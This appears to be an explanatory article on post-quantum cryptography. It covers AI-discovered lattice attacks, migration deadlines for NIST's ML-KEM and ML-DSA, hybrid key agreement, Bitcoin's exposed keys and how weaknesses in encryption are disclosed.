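Both standards depend on a problem called learning with errors. Suppose the secret numbers are x = 2 and y = 3, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. Then 4x + 7y is 12 and 9x + 5y is 16, but the public key contains slightly wrong answers, such as 13 and 15. School algebra would recover x and y from the exact answers, but every known method takes far too long when the answers contain errors and there are at least 512 unknowns, as in ML-KEM. In geometric terms, the attacker has to find the lattice point closest to a given position.

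In an unstructured lattice, the multipliers (4, 7, 9 and 5 in the example) are all random, so 256 equations in 256 unknowns need 65,536 of them. A structured lattice needs only 256, because each row is a shifted copy of the row above. If one row is a, b, c, d, the next is −d, a, b, c. This makes keys much smaller and calculations faster but also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

The designers of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, estimated its security as if its lattice had no structure because the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice" (quoted in the cr.yp.to blog, 2026). Anthropic's quantum attack does use the structure. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that when the repeating blocks are extremely large, a structured lattice is easier to break than an unstructured one of similar size.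 The standards use far smaller blocks, with 256 numbers in ML-KEM and ML-DSA and 512 or 1,024 in FN-DSA, another signature standard.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the other three papers strengthen the theoretical foundation for cryptography based on unstructured lattices. In this field, such a foundation usually consists of theorems showing that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a well-studied lattice problem. These theorems do not prove that the problem is hard, but they limit where a weakness could lie.

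Anthropic also reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on the mainstream lattice systems of either kind. The review group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, considers all this meaningful evidence for unstructured schemes. These schemes are slower than the current standards and need larger keys.

### Why an "asymptotically faster" attack can be slower in practice

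An algorithm is asymptotically faster than another if it takes less time on every input above some size, however large that size may be. The running time of the best earlier attacks on these lattices grows exponentially with the block size n. The review group gives the running time of the new attack as roughly

n^(poly(k) · log n)

where k is the number of blocks, called the rank, and poly(k) is a quantity that grows as some fixed power of k. For a fixed k this is "quasi-polynomial", which is far slower growth than exponential.

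A simplified example shows how such an attack can still be slower than an older one at every practical size. Suppose that the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²). The 2 in n/2 and the 16 are invented.

| Block size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

The new attack overtakes the old one somewhere between 4,096 and 8,192, where both are already hopeless.

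If the real attack took simply n^(log₂ n) operations, it would take 2⁶⁴ at n = 256, which would be alarming. But the rank and the constants that the formula leaves out multiply the exponent many times over. The review group estimates that, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. By comparison, breaking RSA-2048 with Gidney's design takes about 2³³ Toffoli gates.

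Larger versions of the two standards do not help the attacker either, because they raise the rank but keep the block size at 256, and the attack gains its advantage only as the block size grows.

The group still expects improvements soon. It is not yet known whether these will reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. An improved attack would matter only if it beat the existing ones, which are themselves far from feasible. Ryan notes that details such as the size of the errors and the rank strongly affect whether an attack works, so a better formula for very large blocks may bring no gain at 256.

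### What the computer-checked proofs establish

Anthropic published versions of its proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. A successful check establishes that a theorem is true as written in Lean, but not that the Lean version matches the theorem in the paper.

According to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), only AI models had compared the two versions of the lattice results when the papers came out. Anthropic also keeps a list of places where the Lean statements depart from the papers, which Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cites as a reason not to treat the formal proofs as covering every published claim. The review group separately estimated the resources needed to attack real keys, after using AI models to help optimise the attack.

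Comparing a Lean statement with a paper is much less work than checking a long proof by hand. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider made this comparison for a different AI-generated result, the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a somewhat weaker bound.

### Assumptions that nobody has proved

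Nobody has proved that factoring or the lattice problems behind ML-KEM are hard. Cryptographers assume they are, and the main evidence for these "hardness assumptions" is that many capable people have looked for a fast method and failed. Security proofs leave this uncertainty in place because they show only that breaking a scheme would also solve the underlying problem. The two tasks can also differ in difficulty. The cr.yp.to blog points out that Kyber's documentation calls the relevant theorem "non-tight", which means that the scheme could be somewhat easier to break than the problem is to solve.

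In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved two long-standing assumptions in theoretical computer science. The first concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and decades of work had improved it only slightly. The second concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. Researchers had assumed that no method could lower either exponent, but the paper lowered the first to 1.9992 and the second to 2.9995.

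An Anthropic employee asked Claude, in the form of an internal research model, to check and improve some theoretical cryptographic schemes. The schemes' security relied on the difficulty of finding a group of points in a network that are all linked to one another, with link weights that add up to zero. The model instead found a faster algorithm for that problem, without any human input during the session. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the result.

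The algorithm works on a problem about triangles in networks, which amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer are needed. It adapts a 1982 method to skip operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. The authors had tried similar approaches with other formulas, but without success.

Earlier researchers had proved that a fast method for the triangle problem would also give fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Once Claude had a faster method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem, the same proofs gave faster methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems. Linked assumptions can therefore fail together, so the review group recommends combining encryption schemes that depend on different mathematics.

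The improvement is tiny in practice. Leaving aside constant factors, the new 3SUM method saves about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers. The list would need 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers for the method to halve the steps. If the exponent in a 2¹²⁸-step attack on a cipher fell by the same proportion, the number of steps would fall by less than 4%. Other researchers could build on the result quickly, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

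Later in October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the conjecture that some logic puzzles with n yes-or-no variables require a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Samoylova (2026) reported the results for the Russian science site N + 1 in *OpenAI and Anthropic models simultaneously refuted the exponential time hypothesis*. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, more than any computer could store.

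Even so, this result soon affected lattice cryptography. According to the review group, new attacks on structured lattices appeared within five weeks, using OpenAI's refutation and running on ordinary computers. Their running time grows only slightly more slowly than exponentially.

### A stress test or a source of sudden breaks

Anthropic describes its July results as cryptography research "working as intended". Designers propose a scheme, others attack it, and the schemes that survive earn more trust. People found serious flaws this way long before AI systems could. SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. HAWK likewise failed before anyone depended on it. Full AES kept its safety margin, and three of the four lattice papers help defenders.

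Failed attacks are also useful evidence if people outside the AI companies know how much effort went into them. The review group has asked the companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. Without that information, outsiders see mostly the successes, and perhaps not all of those. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, The Guardian reported shortly before the lattice papers came out that AI companies were holding back significant findings.

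The speed of this work adds to the concern. Claude found a weakness in HAWK in 60 hours, under a supervisor who did not specialise in the subject, after two years of expert review had missed it. Anthropic writes that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. Past failures to break a scheme are therefore weaker evidence of its safety than they used to be, because they reflect what human researchers could try.

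Less-studied schemes are probably at greater risk. Claude improved attacks on seven-round AES, one of the most heavily studied targets, by a factor of less than a thousand. By contrast, it turned a purely theoretical attack on 13-round LEA into one that takes under an hour. Two ciphers are too few to establish a pattern, but Anthropic also expects to find dormant weaknesses mainly in little-studied ciphers.

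An attacker would also have less checking to do than a defender, because an attacker needs only an attack that works, and anyone can test one by generating a key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. Defenders also need to assess theoretical attacks, such as the one on AES, to decide whether to replace a scheme. Such an assessment can take experts weeks, and Anthropic expects this checking to become a bottleneck as models produce more results.

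So far, the published results fit the stress-test account better. Each one affects a scheme that was not in use, a deliberately weakened cipher or a lattice far larger than any real key. But ML-KEM already protects most browsers, as well as messages on Signal and iMessage, so a flaw like HAWK's in ML-KEM would be an emergency. Large safety margins would limit the damage, as they did for HAWK-1024, which remained impractical to attack even after the estimated work needed to break it fell by a factor of 2¹⁰⁶.

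Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available, according to Otto, but it says the new attack lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls the result "a limited signal" that researchers could find weaknesses in these lattices. That seems fair for a single attack that is useless at real key sizes. An improved version that needed less computation than existing attacks at a block size of 256 would be a stronger warning.

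## Replacing the world's encryption

A recording of an encrypted message is useful to a thief only if its contents still matter when someone can read it. Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this observation into a rule for deciding when to replace encryption. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the replacement will take, and z the number of years until the old encryption fails. Data are at risk if

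x + y > z

People keep sending data under the old encryption until the last system changes over in year y. Data sent that year must stay secret for x more years, so the old encryption has to remain secure until at least year x + y.

### Mosca's inequality in numbers

Suppose an organisation starts replacing its encryption in 2026 and finishes in 2035, so y is 9. Suppose also that the old encryption fails in 2036, so z is 10. The failure date and the secrecy periods below are only illustrations.

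| Data | Years of secrecy needed (x) | Latest safe year to finish | Exposure if the work ends in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time login code | 0 | 2036 | None |
| Payment card number | 4 | 2032 | 3 years |
| Trade negotiation papers | 10 | 2026 | 9 years |
| Medical record | 25 | 2011 | 24 years |

If the encryption fails in 2031 instead, every date in the third column moves five years earlier. The replacement could also take longer. NIST estimates that adopting the new algorithms across all the technology in use could take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). If it took close to 20 years, even login codes would be at risk.

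New encryption protects only what people send after the change, not medical records that an attacker has already copied under "harvest now, decrypt later". But an early code-breaking quantum computer could not read everything the attacker had stored, because modern web connections each use a fresh key that must be broken separately. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast machine would take 20 minutes per key, so one computer could open about 26,000 connections a year. Its owner would probably start with governments, weapons makers and other valuable targets. Some older systems use one RSA key for years, and breaking that key would open all the traffic recorded under it.

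An organisation has little influence over z. It can lower x a little by deleting data it no longer needs, but its main option is to shorten y.

### Two ways for the old encryption to fail

RSA and elliptic curves could fail because someone builds a large quantum computer, or because someone finds a mathematical shortcut that works on ordinary computers. If the chance of the first within some period is q and the chance of the second is m, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

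1 − (1 − q)(1 − m)

If q is 30% and m is 5%, the result is 33.5%. The value for q is within the range that specialists in the 2024 survey gave for a ten-year horizon, and the value for m is invented.

The two events may not be independent, because the same AI systems could hasten both. Suppose AI research is equally likely to go fast, with q at 50% and m at 9%, or slowly, with q at 10% and m at 1%. The averages are the same as before, and the chance of at least one failure falls only slightly, to 32.7%, but the chance of both rises from 1.5% to 2.3%. Shared causes therefore matter most to anyone relying on two kinds of encryption not to fail together.

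Quantum hardware is likely to give some warning, at least until developers become secretive. A mathematical discovery may give none, as the attack on HAWK showed, and the discoverer might keep it secret. Mosca's z, the time left before encryption can be broken, can then suddenly fall to zero, and everything people send until they finish an emergency replacement is at risk.

Replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with post-quantum schemes removes the known quantum threat, but the new schemes may have undiscovered weaknesses, so organisations also need to be able to replace them quickly.

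### The new standards

In August 2024, NIST published three post-quantum standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

With ML-KEM, a browser makes a new pair of keys and sends the public one to the bank. The bank uses it to encrypt a random secret and sends back the result, and both sides derive their session keys from that secret. The encryption uses the slightly wrong equations described earlier. In a small example, the browser's secret numbers are s = 2 and t = 3, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The public key then contains the equations 4s + 7t ≈ 13 and 9s + 5t ≈ 15.

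To send one bit, the bank adds the two equations, which gives 13s + 12t ≈ 11. It adds a small error of its own, say 1, to make 12. If the bit is 1, it also adds 8, which is about half of 17, and gets 3. It sends 13, 12 and 3. The browser knows s and t and calculates that 13s + 12t is exactly 11. It subtracts 11 from 3 and gets −8, which is the same as 9. Since 9 is close to 8, the bit is 1. If the bit were 0, the difference would be 1, which is close to 0. An eavesdropper without s and t cannot tell a 0 from a 1 once the numbers are large enough.

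SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. To sign a single yes-or-no answer, a signer first picks two random numbers, one for "yes" and one for "no", and publishes their hashes. The signer later reveals the number for the chosen answer, and anyone can check that its hash matches the published one. A forger would have to work backwards from a hash to the number that produced it. Each pair of numbers is safe to use only once, so SLH-DSA organises a vast supply of similar keys into trees of hashes, with one short public key for all of them. The resulting signatures are long. In April 2026, NIST proposed additional versions of SLH-DSA for keys that sign only a limited number of messages, according to the publications list on its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page.

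| Scheme | Purpose | Mathematical basis | Size in bytes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Key agreement | Structured lattices | Middle version: 1,184 for the public key, 1,088 for the reply | Final, 2024 |
| ML-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices | 2,420 to 4,627 per signature | Final, 2024 |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions | 7,856 to 49,856 per signature | Final, 2024 |
| HQC | Key agreement | Error-correcting codes | Smallest version: about 2,200 for the public key, 4,400 for the reply | Chosen in 2025, unfinished |

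NIST chose HQC in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM and expected to finish the standard in 2027. HQC's security depends on how hard it is to remove errors from a scrambled message without knowing how the code was built. This problem is separate from the lattice problems that ML-KEM relies on, so an attack on lattices would not automatically break HQC.

If structured-lattice cryptography were broken tomorrow, organisations could at least sign with SLH-DSA, but NIST has no finished alternative to ML-KEM for key agreement. This gap matters because attackers can already collect encrypted data to decrypt later.

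### From inventory to retirement

The most detailed public plan for replacing a government's encryption is *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memo to US agencies from the director of the White House budget office. Its five phases run from strategy and inventory in 2026 and 2027 to migrating the last systems in 2035.

**Inventory.** An agency first has to find its vulnerable encryption, much of which is inside software libraries, network equipment and products from outside companies. Vought considers manual searches inadequate and recommends tools that scan code and networks. The findings go into a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of the algorithms that each piece of hardware or software uses. Agencies' migration plans were due on 22 October 2026, but the official guidance on what the list must contain is not due until March 2027.

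**Ranking.** Agencies then decide what to replace first. Vought tells them to consider their most important systems and any others that contain data "expected to remain mission-sensitive in 2030". This is a simple version of Mosca's test, with 2030 as the year from which old encryption may no longer be safe. It does not separate data that will lose their value in 2031 from data that must stay secret until 2060, so agencies have to do that themselves.

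Most systems get new key agreement before new signatures, because only key agreement protects against attackers who record encrypted data now to decrypt later. Agencies must support TLS 1.3, the version of the web's security protocol that makes the new key agreement practical, by 2 January 2030. They are supposed to try the changes on small groups of systems first. NIST must start a pilot on some of its own systems by 19 December 2026 and finish it by the end of 2027.

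After adding a new encryption algorithm, administrators also have to switch off the old one. Two computers usually begin a connection by comparing the algorithms they support, and an attacker who can tamper with that exchange may get them to use a weak one. This is called a downgrade attack. Administrators can switch off an old algorithm only once every system that connects to theirs supports the new one.

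Crypto-agility, the ability to switch algorithms while keeping systems secure and running (NIST, 2025), should make the next replacement faster. Vought explains that programmers keep the choice of algorithm in a settings file instead of writing it into the program, so an administrator can change it without a new release. Equipment that stores keys also has to handle several key types and sizes. Software that supports more algorithms offers more opportunities for a downgrade attack, but administrators can limit this risk by allowing only approved algorithms.

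### What the deadlines cover

The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) sets US agencies a deadline of 31 December 2030 for key agreement and 31 December 2031 for digital signatures. Both dates apply to "high value assets" and "high impact systems", where a failure would do the most damage. National security systems follow a separate process under the National Security Agency (NSA).

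Vought's memo extends the 2030 and 2031 deadlines to other systems that hold highly sensitive data or are particularly vulnerable. All remaining systems have until 2035. The memo also gives agencies the general aim of reducing as much quantum risk as is feasible by the end of 2030, but this is not a deadline for every system. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the order brought the government's timetable forward by four to five years, but this is true only of the priority systems.

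Contractors may have less time than the agencies they work for. The order calls for a rule requiring covered contractors to comply with all applicable NIST standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Read literally, that deadline covers digital signatures, for which agencies have until 2031. Officials have until 19 December 2026 to publish the proposed rule, which may clarify whether signatures are included.

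*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the draft that Gidney cited, confirms that NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Organisations may still use deprecated algorithms at their own risk. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that deprecation covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size. The draft had applied the 2030 date only to weaker keys, such as RSA-2048.

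| Place | Early milestone | Priority systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Agency plans by October 2026 | Key agreement by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Inventory and initial plan by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union | National plans begun by end of 2026 | High-risk uses by end of 2030 | Medium-risk uses by end of 2035, others where feasible |
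| Australia | Plan by end of 2026, work begun by end of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2030 |
| China | Call for new algorithms in February 2025 | None announced with the call | None announced with the call |

The UK dates are guidance from its National Cyber Security Centre, and the EU dates are from a roadmap that member states agreed in 2025. Summaries often mix different kinds of milestone. For example, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for protecting critical government systems. But the UK's 2028 date is for finishing the inventory and plan, and the most important replacements are due in 2031. Australia has the strictest timetable in the table. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, from the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA,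 lists 2030 as Australia's date for completing the whole transition.

China is choosing its own algorithms, while the US order directs the State Department to encourage other countries to adopt NIST's. If both efforts succeed, companies that operate in both markets will probably have to support two sets of standards, which is another reason to build agile systems.

Deadlines have generally moved earlier. *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) covers 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep choosing earlier dates. Some companies have set earlier targets than governments have. Google and Microsoft aim to finish in 2029, according to Coker, and Cloudflare now aims for 2027.

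The 2035 dates look late. A code-breaking machine could plausibly arrive in the early 2030s, which would leave low-priority systems using breakable encryption for several years. Governments accept that risk because they cannot replace everything at once, but an agency that has ranked its systems badly would also leave important ones exposed during those years.

### Web traffic, certificates and government systems

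Key agreement on the web has changed quickly. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that most human traffic to its network was using post-quantum key agreement by the last week of October 2025. Cloudflare's review of that year put the share at 52% (Cloudflare, 2025), and it had reached 73% by December 2026. This part of the transition was unusually easy because a few companies make the main browsers and update them automatically, and Cloudflare could turn on support on its own servers for its customers. The figures cover only connections between people and Cloudflare, not company networks, factory equipment or the links from Cloudflare to its customers' own servers.

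Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, relays a finding by MITRE, a US research organisation, that products with the new key agreement are already shipping while signatures lag. One reason is that attackers can't use a quantum computer to forge signatures until a powerful enough one exists. Another is that the new signatures are much larger. Slides by Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, show that an elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 and its public key another 1,312. Vought's memo puts ML-DSA signatures at about one to two kilobytes, which is too low.

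A typical web connection carries five signatures and two public keys, because several organisations vouch for the certificate. These take about 450 bytes with elliptic curves but would take 14,724 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA, which would noticeably slow some connections.

Merkle tree certificates avoid most of that extra data. The issuer hashes each certificate in a large batch, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash is left. It signs only that last hash, which browsers download in advance. A website proves that its certificate belongs to the batch by sending the hashes a browser needs to compute that last hash from the certificate. For a batch of about a million certificates, this takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The connection still needs one signature and one public key, which bring the total to about 4,400 bytes.

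Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) describes a new issuer designed to produce these certificates in large numbers. GeekRadar reports that the company aims to be ready by the end of March 2027. According to Zorz's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026), Cloudflare also needs browser and operating-system makers to trust its certificates and has applied to four of their approval programmes.

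Governments have made less progress than browsers. *Quantum Computing* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined how 24 federal agencies had prepared, including their inventories, funding and testing. None had fully carried out the three practices it assessed. GAO blamed a lack of cryptographic expertise, of methods for listing vulnerable systems and estimating costs, and of plans for testing. It made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. GAO first issued the report confidentially in September 2025, so the findings predate the June 2026 order. Agencies may have improved since then, but setting a new deadline won't quickly end the shortage of cryptographic expertise.

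Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost. In 2024, the White House's cyber office estimated that US civilian agencies would spend about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, but called the figure very uncertain. The estimate excludes national security systems and the private sector. If agencies do not know which of their systems are vulnerable, any estimate based on their reports is unreliable. The 2026 order provides no money of its own, and its requirements are "subject to the availability of appropriations".

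### Devices that nobody can update

Some equipment will never run the new algorithms. A smart card may have too little memory, and an industrial controller may have no way to receive new software. Vought's memo tells agencies to identify such systems and prioritize them for replacement or shutdown. In the meantime, an agency can put a newer device in front of an old one to encrypt its traffic. The memo recommends placing the newer device as close to the old one as possible, because traffic between the two remains vulnerable.

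For long-lived devices, new signatures can be more urgent than new key agreement. A car or a satellite checks that its software updates are genuine by using a public key that the manufacturer installed, sometimes permanently. Anyone who can forge the matching signature can install their own software. In Mosca's inequality, the life of the device therefore replaces the secrecy period. If a factory keeps building cars with an elliptic-curve key until 2029 and each car lasts 15 years, the last ones will be on the road until 2044. The manufacturer has to choose a new signature scheme before it designs the car, regardless of the deadline for government websites. For this reason, the NSA put software and firmware signing near the front of its 2022 timetable for national security systems.

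### Bitcoin's exposed keys

Cryptocurrencies use elliptic-curve signatures to prove ownership, so anyone who works out a private key from a public one can spend the coins. Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031* reports a warning from a board at the exchange Coinbase that about seven million bitcoin are at risk. That is roughly a third of all bitcoin in existence.

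The exposure depends on how the owner stored the coins. Many of Bitcoin's earliest payments put the full public key on the public record. More than a million coins are exposed this way, and many have not moved for over a decade. Most later addresses contain only a hash of the key, which a quantum computer cannot usefully reverse. But spending from such an address reveals the key, so any coins left there or received there later are exposed. A newer address type, Taproot, puts a public key on the record from the start. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, has a broader problem because people normally keep using one account, which reveals its public key with the first payment they send.

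Because no company can order Bitcoin's users to change, the network's developers and operators first have to agree on a new signature scheme. Each owner then has to move their coins to a new kind of address. An ML-DSA signature and public key together take nearly 40 times as much space as the elliptic-curve pair Bitcoin uses now. Space in Bitcoin's record is limited, so the network could process fewer payments unless its users also agreed to raise the limit.

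Bitcoins with lost keys would remain exposed even after a perfect upgrade, because nobody can move them. In 2025, the developer Jameson Lopp and others proposed that the network eventually stop accepting the old signatures, which would freeze any coins still protected by them. Supporters prefer this to letting the first owner of a code-breaking machine take a fortune. Opponents object that it would confiscate property from owners who had merely failed to act in time. A bank could issue new credentials to its customers, but Bitcoin has nobody who can verify owners without relying on the old signatures.

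### The dispute over hybrids

Most of the web's new key agreement is hybrid, meaning it runs ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve scheme together. The browser sends a public key for each, the server responds to both, and the two sides combine the shared secrets to produce their session keys. An attacker has to break both schemes to read the traffic.

Combining the elliptic curve with ML-KEM reduces the risk of failure. If the curve has a 33.5% chance of failing within ten years, as in the earlier example, and ML-KEM has a 5% chance (an invented figure), the chance that both fail is about 1.7%. The true figure is higher if the same AI systems could break both. In the combination most browsers use, the elliptic curve adds only 64 bytes to the 2,272 that ML-KEM needs.

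Daniel Bernstein, who designed that elliptic curve and worked on competitors to the scheme that became ML-KEM, is the best-known advocate of hybrids. He sets out his case in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog. His most practical argument is that hybrids protect against software bugs. The reference software for ML-KEM has needed three rounds of emergency patches against timing attacks, in which an attacker works out a computer's secret key from tiny differences in how long its calculations take. Most other ML-KEM software needed patches for the same kind of flaw. Such bugs can let an attacker defeat ML-KEM even if its mathematics is sound, but the elliptic-curve layer would still protect the connection.

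He also points to the history of lattice attacks. In 2010, researchers estimated that breaking one scheme with 256-dimensional lattices would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Many small improvements have since lowered that estimate so much that newer designs use much larger lattices. More speedups appeared in October and December 2025, and another in February 2026 used the structure of ML-KEM's lattices to save attackers a small amount of work.

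Supporters of using ML-KEM alone reply that no known attack comes close to breaking it. One supporter quoted in the blog also cites a theorem linking random lattice problems of this kind to the hardest ones, and claims that RSA and elliptic curves never had such support. Bernstein answers that the theorem applies only to much larger lattices. The best complete proof, from 2023, requires more than 10,000 dimensions even for a simpler scheme, while ML-KEM uses at most 1,024.

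Bernstein adds that elliptic curves do have such a link. Suppose a method finds d from a point dG for randomly chosen points but fails on one particular point. Someone can add a random multiple rG to that point, use the method on the resulting random point to get d + r, and subtract r to find d. Bernstein is right on both claims, though neither shows that ML-KEM is weak.

The better arguments against hybrids are about engineering. Vought warns that they bring their own risks and calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". According to EconoTimes, NIST accepts that they may help but warns of added costs and security risks. Two schemes need more code, which means more places for bugs, and small devices may not have room for both. An organisation that adopts a hybrid may also have to migrate again, since the elliptic-curve half gives no protection once a quantum computer can break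 it.

Official advice on hybrids is divided. The German and French cybersecurity agencies recommend them, while the NSA does not require them because it is confident in the new algorithms. In 2024, Bernstein replied to Moody's NIST forum post, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), asking whether phasing out elliptic curves would also ban hybrids. NIST's final report allows for them, and Ivezic notes that the report confirms a way for vendors to get hybrid key agreement certified for federal use.

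In the summer of 2026, the dispute reached the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Its members were considering a specification for using ML-KEM alone in TLS, after an earlier attempt to approve it had failed. Bernstein argued that buyers would take approval as an endorsement of dropping the elliptic-curve layer. He also asked whether the attacks that had already defeated the most highly structured lattices would extend to the kind ML-KEM uses. Five months later, Anthropic's quantum attack worked on that kind, but only for lattices far larger than ML-KEM's.

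For key agreement, the case for hybrids is now stronger than the case against them. Browsers already run them with little overhead, and a failure can't be repaired afterwards because attackers keep the encrypted traffic they have recorded. The case is less clear for signatures. A hybrid signature requires two signatures on the same data, and it is only as strong as the weaker one if any checker accepts either alone. Website owners can also replace a broken signature scheme before an attacker exploits it, provided they learn of the weakness in time. Devices with permanent keys are the main exception.

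Even for key agreement, today's hybrids of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM add less protection for data that must stay secret for decades. The data is exposed if both schemes are broken before it loses its value, even if they are broken years apart. Suppose that the schemes fail independently, and that over 25 years the elliptic curve has an 80% chance of failing and ML-KEM a 10% chance. Adding the elliptic curve then lowers the risk only from 10% to 8%. Pairing ML-KEM with a scheme based on different mathematics, such as HQC, would lower it to 1% if HQC also had a 10% chance of failing. Organisations with such secrets therefore have the most to gain from HQC, the backup standard that NIST has yet to finish.

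## Who decides when a weakness in encryption is made public

An organisation can rank its systems for replacement only if it knows which encryption is weak, but the people who discover a weakness may keep it secret. In December 2026, two AI companies and the US government confirmed that they knew of weaknesses in encryption now in use, but did not say which encryption. Security researchers developed their long-standing customs for reporting flaws to deal with software bugs, and these customs are a poor guide to handling a flaw in mathematics.

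### How researchers report software bugs

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a bug first tells the software's maker privately. The maker writes and tests a patch, and the two agree on a date to release it with a description of the bug. A deadline stops the maker from putting off the work. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the maker releases a patch in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch.

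The best-known case in encryption software is Heartbleed, from 2014. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes it as a bug in OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption library, that let attackers read a server's memory, including keys and passwords. Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently. OpenSSL's developers released a fix the day the bug became public. The fix was short because the program had only failed to check the length of a request. Administrators could install it immediately and then replace any keys that attackers might have copied.

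### Why a mathematical weakness is harder

No patch can repair a mathematical weakness, so users have to move to a different scheme, which takes years rather than 90 days. When Claude found the attack on HAWK, Anthropic could warn the designers in June and publish in July because nobody depended on the scheme. But thousands of companies have built RSA and elliptic curves into browsers, bank systems, cars and satellites, and warning all of them privately about a weakness would be much the same as publishing it.

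Even a hint that a weakness exists can help an attacker. Most searches for mathematical weaknesses fail, and researchers rarely know whether a search is worth continuing. News that an attack exists removes that doubt. Claude found its attack on seven-round AES only after a researcher told it to keep looking. A rival laboratory that knew which scheme was weak could tell its own models to keep looking too, and spend its whole budget on that scheme.

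Staying silent also has a drawback, because users who don't know about the danger have less reason to hurry. The discoverer has to weigh how much disclosure would speed up defenders against how much it would speed up attackers. The table compares three choices, using invented figures. Exposure is the time between attackers finding the weakness and defenders replacing the last system.

| Choice | Years to replace the scheme | If attackers are far behind | If attackers are close behind |
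|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 8 | Found after 6 years, exposure 2 years | Found after 2 years, exposure 6 years |
| Warn without naming the scheme | 5 | Found after 4 years, exposure 1 year | Found after 1.5 years, exposure 3.5 years |
| Name the scheme but withhold the method | 4 | Found after 1 year, exposure 3 years | Found after 1 year, exposure 3 years |

If attackers are far behind, a warning that doesn't name the weak scheme works best. If they are close behind, they will soon find the weakness anyway, and naming the scheme is slightly better because it speeds up the replacement by a year. If naming it didn't save that year, the warning without the name would be better in both cases. The US government and the AI companies chose not to name the scheme. Whether they were right depends mainly on how close other researchers are to finding the weakness and how much faster people would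 act if they knew more.

### Private reports and public rumours

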